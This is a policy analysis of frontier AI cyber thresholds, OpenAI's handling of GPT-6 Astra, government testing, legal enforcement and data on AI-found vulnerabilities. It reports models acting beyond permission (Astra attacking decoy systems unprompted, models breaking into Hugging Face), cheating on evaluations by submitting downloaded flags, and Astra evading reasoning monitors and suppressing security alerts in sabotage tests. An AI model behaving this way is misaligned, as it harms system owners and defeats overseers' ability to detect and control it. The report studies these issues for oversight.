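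This result is less reassuring than that of OpenAI's own test, in which Astra never attacked the decoy targets. The scenarios were different, and Astra often considered that AISI's might be a simulation, so neither result reliably shows how often Astra would attack in the real world. OpenAI's threshold also doesn't account for this finding because it is based on ability. It would give two equally skilled models the same rating even if one sometimes attacked strangers' systems unprompted and therefore needed stricter safeguards.

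Cheating by models can also distort the scores. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. In one example from CAISI, GPT-5 downloaded a published solution to a challenge in Cybench, the public set that Anthropic also used, and submitted the flag it found there. CAISI identified three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3, another OpenAI model, but none for the other models it checked. These are small numbers in a set of 40 tasks, but testers who looked only at the score would have counted them as hacking skill.

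### Grades without thresholds

AISI grades models, but in its blog posts up to late October 2026 it has not announced a threshold, meaning a score set in advance that triggers a consequence. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks, for example, but AISI has not said what should happen at 70% or 90%. In May, AISI wrote that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

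The closest thing to a threshold that AISI has published may be a November 2024 template for part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The template covers how to argue that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A developer could use such an argument to show that its model is below a threshold, but somebody else would still have to set the threshold.

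A government tester has good reasons not to set a threshold. If AISI had announced in March 2026 that any model able to finish The Last Ones needed special safeguards, Mythos Preview would have crossed that threshold within weeks, and Kimi K3 by July. Yet AISI says that success on the range doesn't show what a model can do to well-defended systems. AISI would also have had to keep revising any fixed score as models mastered the tests. And developers might be less willing to share unreleased models with a tester whose verdict could stop a launch.

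Without a government threshold, a developer's own staff usually decide what an outside tester's score means. A minister or customer who reads that a model completed 22 of 32 steps can't tell whether the model is too dangerous to release. Testers could reduce this problem without setting a binding limit by stating in advance which results would change their advice to the government.

### What the testers can require

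When the British government set up AISI in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on securing their models as "voluntary collaborations", and it has separate partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. CAISI also works by agreement. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, building on earlier partnerships it had renegotiated.

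Testers also need this cooperation for technical reasons. To measure what a closed model can do, they need a version with its outer safeguards switched off, which only the developer can supply. This dependence can cause problems. AISI had intended to monitor its cyber tests of Astra using summaries of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's card says that up to 80% of such summaries were missing in long simulated attacks.

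Testers have much more freedom with open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. The drawback is that by then everyone else can download the model too. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in the days before its planned open release, but could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

The US government can restrict a model, but it put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a reported bypass, not a score set by CAISI.

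Other countries' institutes have also tested AI systems' hacking abilities. In a joint exercise that AISI reported in July 2025, several institutes tried out ways of testing AI agents, including on cybersecurity. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods, which has to happen before any shared threshold can be set.

The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers on paper. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and the European Commission, which it is part of, can request access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act sets a numerical threshold for computing power, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For hacking, however, the EU's code of practice has developers define their own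 tiers of risk, as OpenAI did in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so an EU evaluation would start from the developer's own cyber threshold.

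## What must a developer do once a model crosses the threshold?

At OpenAI, a High rating limits how the company may release a model, and a Critical rating can stop it from developing the model. When OpenAI first suspected that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, it paused some of the work, added safeguards, and released the model within four weeks. It has apparently never published the Critical standard that its framework required it to specify first. State and EU laws give regulators some power to hold a company to its own framework, but the document OpenAI uses to comply with those laws seems to leave out the duty to halt development.

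### What OpenAI must do at High and at Critical

Once a model reaches the High capability threshold in cybersecurity, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to apply strong security controls while developing it. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to outsiders, and safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully before it uses the model on a large scale internally. It must also contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

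The security controls at this level are fairly conventional and include strict limits on staff access, encryption, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. For misuse, OpenAI has to show that it has blocked each plausible route to severe harm in at least one of three ways: the model refuses to help even when users try to trick it, monitoring catches abusers in time, or OpenAI gives access only to people it trusts. OpenAI gives examples of each but no fixed checklist. It then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but sets no numerical standard for this.

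If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. This makes sense for hacking, because a model that can break into hardened systems might attack OpenAI's own infrastructure, and anyone who stole it could use it without OpenAI's safeguards.

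The word "specified" makes the requirement to halt weak. OpenAI could write a standard one day and resume work the next, as long as it judged its current safeguards adequate. It doesn't have to publish the standard or get outside approval for it.

OpenAI's 2023 rule was stricter as written. It allowed OpenAI to keep developing a model only if the model's risk with safeguards in place was High or lower, and to deploy it only if that risk was Medium or lower. OpenAI measured this risk by retesting the model with its safeguards on, a method it later called flawed. OpenAI was right to want direct tests of each safeguard, but it replaced a clear limit with a judgement.

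OpenAI's leadership makes that judgement. It appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without them. A board committee can review its decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and conclude that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. It doesn't appear to have used this exception for Astra.

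### What OpenAI did in August and September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and began pausing all internal activities involving the model that did not meet its new security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every agentic use of Astra (any use in which the model takes actions through tools), including in training and testing.

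The monitoring starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token. If they flag something, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour is short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to exploit a hardened kernel, but an agent that already had stolen passwords could do a lot of damage in an hour. OpenAI says the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

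OpenAI had separately paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. In mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were also still on hold, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first. On 1 September it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

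OpenAI delayed parts of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, which is not a halt in the ordinary sense of the word. In OpenAI's defence, the duty to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and by the time OpenAI concluded that Astra had done so, it also believed the safeguards were sufficient. On this reading, the duty never took effect, and OpenAI deserves credit for slowing down before it had to. The framework also calls for extra safeguards on a model that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, and OpenAI added them.

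But this reading lets a developer decide when its duty begins. If OpenAI had given Astra the rating in mid-August, when many workloads did not yet meet the new security requirements, it would have had to stop all development or show that it had specified a Critical standard. It avoided that choice by gathering evidence for another two weeks. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the rating for this reason, but the framework would let a company do so.

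### Was there a Critical standard?

OpenAI's published examples of safeguards cover only the High threshold, and it released Astra before revising the framework. The closest it has to a standard for Critical is two goals in its 1 September post. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must stop attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain serious harm that the model causes on its own initiative.

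These goals match the definition of Critical well, but they include no pass mark. A reader can't tell what refusal rate, or what delay in catching a rogue agent, would have made OpenAI postpone the release further. Astra's system card also lists three catastrophes that OpenAI used to assess the risk: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international finance that costs billions of dollars. The card summarises the internal report that OpenAI's leadership used to decide that the safeguards were sufficient.

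Critics can fairly object that one company wrote the test, marked it in under four weeks and kept the marking scheme private. OpenAI was also still writing rules for training after Astra's release. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The paper offered only "initial guidelines" for that documentation, and OpenAI was still working on a framework a month after restarting its own largest run. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* again set out OpenAI's safeguards: sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

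Who did the assessing is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before the Astra decisions. OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. Its framework requires it to specify a standard but not to publish it, and describing its defences in detail would help attackers get round them. OpenAI could have rated Astra High by arguing that two hardened products were not "many", but it chose the stricter rating. It also published unfavourable results, including evidence that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its framework, but it could have published a few pass marks, such as the share of expert attacks its safeguards had to withstand, without helping attackers much.

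### Refusals, classifiers and monitors

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison is probably a little unfair to Sol because, according to the system card, OpenAI had other AI models write its fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. But half of those prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so practice against the same attacker can't fully explain Astra's high score.

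An 8.5% failure rate is still high against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one trick will often refuse similar ones. OpenAI therefore also runs a harder test, in which the attacker adapts over a long conversation and the model must resist every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models there too.

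Refusals are the first layer of protection. Classifiers also screen requests and the model's activity for signs of cyber abuse, and OpenAI looks for abuse afterwards and can ban accounts. Abuse is harder to detect when an attacker splits an operation into innocent-looking pieces across several conversations or accounts. OpenAI has extended its monitoring across conversations for accounts it considers risky, and Astra refuses most of their requests that could serve either attack or defence. An attacker with a clean record would not face this stricter treatment at first.

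A third system watches for harmful actions that the user didn't ask for. It reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools for customers, and can pause or end the task. It runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step in advance, so some harmful actions could finish before it intervenes.

This layer depends partly on the model's written reasoning, and Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told the models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI also told Astra to sabotage a simulated copy of the company's internal systems without being noticed. Astra often evaded monitors that checked only its reasoning, but almost never evaded a specialised monitor that also checked its actions. However, it sometimes kept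 OpenAI's production system from raising the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

Astra was following instructions in these sabotage tests, so they measure what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But for a model rated Critical, the monitors have to work even if the alignment training has failed, and the test results suggest that OpenAI should rely on monitors that can see the model's actions.

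### Daybreak Blue and Red

Software defenders often need the same help as attackers. OpenAI tries to separate the two groups through Daybreak, a programme for vetted security workers. On 10 August it expanded the programme with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer cyber restrictions, for finding and patching flaws, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for developing exploits and testing the defences of systems that the user has permission to attack.

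Applicants must verify their identity, accept limits and monitoring, and sign legal statements about how they will use the model. From 1 September, OpenAI also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that companies including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike may build the models into their own security products and services. OpenAI must then rely partly on those companies to know who their customers are.

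What a model will do depends heavily on the user's access. OpenAI reports that the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, while the version with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For red-teaming, in which defenders attack a system with its owner's permission, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Both versions have the same underlying ability, so the main safeguard against misuse by a Blue user is OpenAI's decision about whom to trust. The security keys are needed because a stolen Blue account would be valuable to a criminal.

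Blue access still blocks the most dangerous work. On a test of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins, Astra with Blue access completed 3.5%. OpenAI reports 2.0% for Sol with the same access and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

These tiers work in roughly the same way as Anthropic's decisions to give Mythos to approved organisations and put classifiers on Fable, though no cyber threshold required Anthropic to do either. OpenAI also created Daybreak Red for models it had rated only High. Both companies now control who can use the ability, regardless of what their frameworks require.

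### What the safeguards cost defenders

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, OpenAI let most security workers use Astra for defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked the creation of exploits. A small group of testers got access for advanced work first, and OpenAI planned to open Astra to Daybreak Blue members later.

A maintainer without that access can ask Astra to look for flaws but usually can't get a working demonstration of one. Without demonstrations, a maintainer with hundreds of reports will struggle to decide what to fix first. Large security firms can pass OpenAI's vetting easily, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may not know the programme exists.

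Axios reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from all the leading models. OpenAI quotes Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an early customer, as saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish some tasks that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its launch post, and it covers only one firm, but it gives some idea of what defenders without access might be missing.

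OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop work unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. When that happens, users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review what happened and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI admitted that Astra would launch with more friction than it ultimately intended. That is a reasonable choice for the first few weeks of a Critical model, since OpenAI can loosen an overcautious filter later but can't take back an exploit. If it leaves the restrictions in place for long, they will increasingly burden defenders who have done nothing wrong.

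### Can anyone enforce a developer's own threshold?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large AI developer to publish a framework, describe in it how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is less than OpenAI spent on a single run of its Linux pipeline, but a public finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and change them later, provided it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

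What a developer must do therefore depends largely on which document counts as its framework. For California, OpenAI has chosen its Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework. Its top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, including the functional zero-day exploits, but its section on safety mitigations omits the duty to halt. In that section, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it may approve further development if it finds the risk acceptable. The document covers models used only inside the company in some cases, all of which concern risks from models that evade human oversight.

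OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. California could therefore probably act if OpenAI released a model despite judging its risk unacceptable, but would find it much harder to penalise OpenAI for failing to halt development. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general might be able to use that rule if OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework, although the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

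New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, too late to cover Astra's release. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If the audits cover compliance with a developer's own framework, an auditor might be able to ask for the standard the public hasn't seen.

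The EU's code of practice comes closest to a duty to halt. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the fine could be hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. The developer still decides what counts as acceptable, so a regulator would have to show that the developer's reasoning was inadequate or that the developer ignored its own criteria.

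Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the EU rules also require OpenAI to consider, at least every six months, whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes the model's abilities or if new integrations increase the risk. These requirements could apply to a case like Sol's, in which a model rated below Critical did more once OpenAI gave it better tools.

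| Law or code | Does it make the developer's own threshold enforceable? | Does it name vulnerability discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if the threshold is in the framework published under the law | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably in a similar way, from 2027 | Apparently not |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably in a similar way, from 2027, with audits from 2028 | Apparently not |
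| EU code of practice | Indirectly, through the AI Act | Yes, as one source of cyber risk |

The EU code lists automated vulnerability discovery among the ways a model could make cyberattacks worse, and OpenAI uses the same phrase in its governance framework. The code therefore requires a company to consider this ability when it assesses risk, but does not require it to treat any particular discovery as crossing a threshold. California's law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It is less clear whether the law covers a criminal who uses a model to find a zero-day and then carries out the attack themselves, which is one of the main dangers that OpenAI's misuse safeguards address.

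In October, OpenAI called on governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to enact binding safety and security requirements, and to make AI developers, users, and the companies that run or offer the developers' models secure the systems they control. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress that would each create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three had become law by early December.

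## Do the zero-days that models find lead to more attacks or to more repairs?

Developers set cyber thresholds on the assumption that a model able to find and exploit flaws at scale makes severe harm more likely. So far, people using AI to search for flaws have greatly increased the number of both published vulnerabilities and patches. Attackers are exploiting more flaws too, but that increase is smaller and seems to come mainly from N-days. In the best-documented case of criminals using AI to build a zero-day exploit, the attack apparently failed. The clearest problem is that open-source maintainers can't fix flaws nearly as fast as models find them.

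### Was Mythos Preview really better at finding flaws?

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. It assessed exploitation by combining scores from about fifteen benchmarks into one index, and discovery by using vulnerability records from 21 organisations and reports from companies in Project Glasswing.

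On the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, a rough estimate with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend had continued, the best models would have reached that level around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models, partly because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead was short-lived, since GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by early September.

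The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. The 21 organisations' count of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, and the same money spent on an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could settle the question. SEC-bench Pro is arguably one, since GPT-5.5 solved only 58% of it.

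There is some evidence that weaker models would have done nearly as well. AISLE, a security startup, says that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it unaided. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. However, curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, so even an excellent model may have had little left to find.

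Glasswing's partners were more impressed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of bug. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that the new model's practical advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This advantage is important because people have to check every report.

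If this is right, restricting the best model limits exploitation more than discovery. The year's totals are consistent with this. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, credits Anthropic with 442 published vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total. VulnCheck attributes most of this year's increase in published vulnerabilities to AI, so other people using other tools must have found nearly all of the extra ones.

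### Twice as many flaws, and how many more exploited?

A published vulnerability normally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared public catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tally gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that are exploited stayed at 1.4%, the number exploited would double along with the total, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

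The actual increase is probably smaller, because the share used to be higher. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026). VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). If the share has stayed at 1.4% since June, the 2026 total is already about 1,400, nearly 60% higher, with almost seven weeks of the year left.

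That is an extrapolation, and the direct counts show more modest growth. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the first half of the year. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) relays figures from Cisco's threat researchers, who used the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks. *Google* (Greig, 2026) gives numbers from a Google study of January to August.

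| List of exploited flaws | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10%, to 495 |
| US government's | October 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google's | January to August 2026 | From 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

On all three lists, attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, but the number has grown more slowly than the number published.

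The falling share is not strong evidence that AI finds harmless bugs. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability statistics, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because the published total has grown partly as a result of more organisations being able to issue CVE numbers. VulnCheck's 1.4% also compares exploited flaws of any age with newly published ones, so it isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a given new flaw. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, as Garrity points out, so more of the new flaws may still be exploited.

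### Google's study of 2026

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, is an observational study of records. Google's threat analysts tracked how many flaws were disclosed each month, counted those both disclosed and exploited within the eight-month study period, and compared the flaws' types and risk levels. The narrow counting rule helps explain why Google counted 141 exploited flaws while VulnCheck counted 495 over a shorter period.

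The analysts concluded that AI is "measurably changing" how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and which kinds they find. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that the flaws AI discovered were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. This could be because AI is better at finding such flaws, or because researchers point it at software where those flaws are common.

Google attributes the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly turning serious known flaws into working attacks, rather than to "a flood of new zero-days". It suggests attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the patch fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

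VulnCheck's figures fit that explanation. In 2025, attackers had exploited 28.9% of the flaws on its list on or before the day of publication, its closest measure of zero-day use. The share was 23.4% in the first half of 2026, and the number fell from about 128 flaws per half-year to about 116. Garrity also found that the median time from publication to known exploitation had dropped from 120 days to 80. But about 200 flaws had reached the list within a month of publication, much the same as in earlier years, so the evidence that attackers are getting faster is mixed.

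Most of the extra harm so far may therefore have come from models that help attackers use known flaws. That ability counts towards OpenAI's High threshold but not towards the exploit criterion for its Critical threshold.

### Attacks that used flaws found by AI

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group had written a Python program to bypass two-factor authentication (the second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone) in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The group planned to use it on a large scale. Google alerted the vendor, which released a patch, and thinks it may have prevented the attack. Errors in the criminals' set-up probably also hindered them.

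Google said it had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to discover the flaw and to exploit it. The published clues, a made-up severity score, textbook formatting and unusually detailed help text, are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit. They are much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code. Google may have had other evidence. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that Google thought Claude Mythos was unlikely to be the model involved, so if a model did find the flaw, it was probably one that was easier to access.

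Other cases link AI to the discovery much more firmly, but in those cases defenders found the flaw. An agent from Hacktron AI autonomously found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within a week. Some stole data and others installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. By then the flaw was an N-day, and the attackers didn't need AI to discover it because they could locate it from the disclosure.

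Claude found a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that lets anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck saw attackers use it against its canaries, real vulnerable machines that it puts online to attract attacks. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited, including this one. In a wider set of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. AI-found flaws that defenders disclose therefore seem to be about as dangerous as any others, but this sample doesn't cover flaws that attackers find and keep to themselves.

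That gap is serious because unnoticed attacks can't be counted. Google Cloud warned that its list of the zero-days exploited in 2025 might be incomplete. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites RAND's estimate that a zero-day exploit stays useful for an average of 6.9 years after it is privately discovered. On that estimate, some flaws that AI found in 2026 might not become public until the 2030s.

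Safeguards also make the small number of known attacks hard to interpret, because Anthropic and OpenAI limited who could build exploits with their strongest models. The attacks may be rare because these measures worked, or because attackers get what they want from N-days and stolen passwords. The records don't show which explanation is right. Open-weight models will provide a better test as they catch up, since anyone can remove their refusals. The government testers estimate that they lag by four to seven months, so the relevant data may be available soon. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), from 16 November, already describes attackers moving towards autonomous attacks, which need not involve zero-days.

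Finally, the counts weight every exploited flaw equally. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for the first half of the year were in website management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. OpenAI's framework addresses far more severe harm, and one attack on a power grid could do more harm than all those plugin attacks together. Such disasters were always likely to be rare, so a year without one is weak evidence about the risk.

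### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

Microsoft has shown how fast a well-staffed company can repair its software. According to Hinton, it released about 100 fixes a month before June 2026. It released 975 in September and 1,415 in October, and the October total alone was more than a year's worth at the old pace. Attackers had already exploited three of the flaws fixed in September and one of those fixed in October. Microsoft seems to have fixed nearly all the others before attackers exploited them.

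Open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, is in a much worse position. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found there. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that in early November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Over the previous two months, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 candidate flaws to its total, while the number marked as fixed had risen by 15.

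The number of fixes is probably higher than that. Anthropic (2026) says on its dashboard that maintainers have released patches for 629 of the flaws it reported, whether or not they replied to the report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that VulnCheck used the lower figure, and that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. The trend is also less bleak than VulnCheck suggests. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November the share was 12%.

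Even so, maintainers patched only about 100 of these flaws a month in that period, across 680 projects by the end. At that rate they would need nearly four years to deal with the reports they already have, although some will turn out to be wrong.

The first delay is checking, because a model produces a candidate in minutes or hours, but a person then has to confirm that it is real and judge how much it matters. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates, about one in six. They confirmed 94.2% of those as real, but that figure includes bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

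To get round this, Anthropic now sends some reports to maintainers without the independent check, often because they asked for everything. This leaves the checking to maintainers, who have the least time to spare. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 that he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still awaiting a verdict. Severity ratings add to the burden. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its finds as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude far more often in April, so maintainers, who know how people use their software, may apply a stricter test.

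Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, each with evidence that a maintainer can reproduce, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is tiny and Cornelißen has an interest in the result, but the method is plausible. The extra checking does limit how many flaws one can report.

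A patch then protects only those who install it. Few organisations can keep up with 100,000 vulnerabilities a year, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that they should prioritise patches by known exploitation, exposure and business impact as well as severity scores. Publishing a fix also starts a race between attackers and the organisations that need to install it. On 8 November, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system. Attackers hit five of them on VulnCheck's canaries within 24 hours, and some stole database passwords (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). A clinic that updates its software once a month would have been too late, whether or not AI found the flaws.

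Cisco's researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. RUSI's commentary likewise places the main danger in the period before defenders adapt, and notes that automated hacking tools caused similar fears in the 2000s before defenders adopted them too. This forecast is reasonable for companies like Microsoft, but less convincing for software that nobody is paid to maintain or devices that rarely get updates.

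Meanwhile, keeping a flaw secret until someone fixes it has become riskier. Between September and November, the number of entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to about 1,670. Anthropic's own models may have found some of these bugs twice, but Anthropic also says that different models increasingly find the same bugs. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days, down from 90, before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw. The change applies to flaws it reports from January 2027.

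If attackers with similar models are likely to find a flaw anyway, a long period of secrecy leaves users exposed without knowing it. But a short period can also expose them. Under a 30-day limit, the Dolby flaw would have been public for 109 days before the first phone maker patched it, instead of 28. Anthropic says it will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update. For other software, it is counting on AI to speed up repairs as much as it has sped up discovery. The ledger does not yet show that happening.

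## Should a real zero-day find trigger safeguards by itself?

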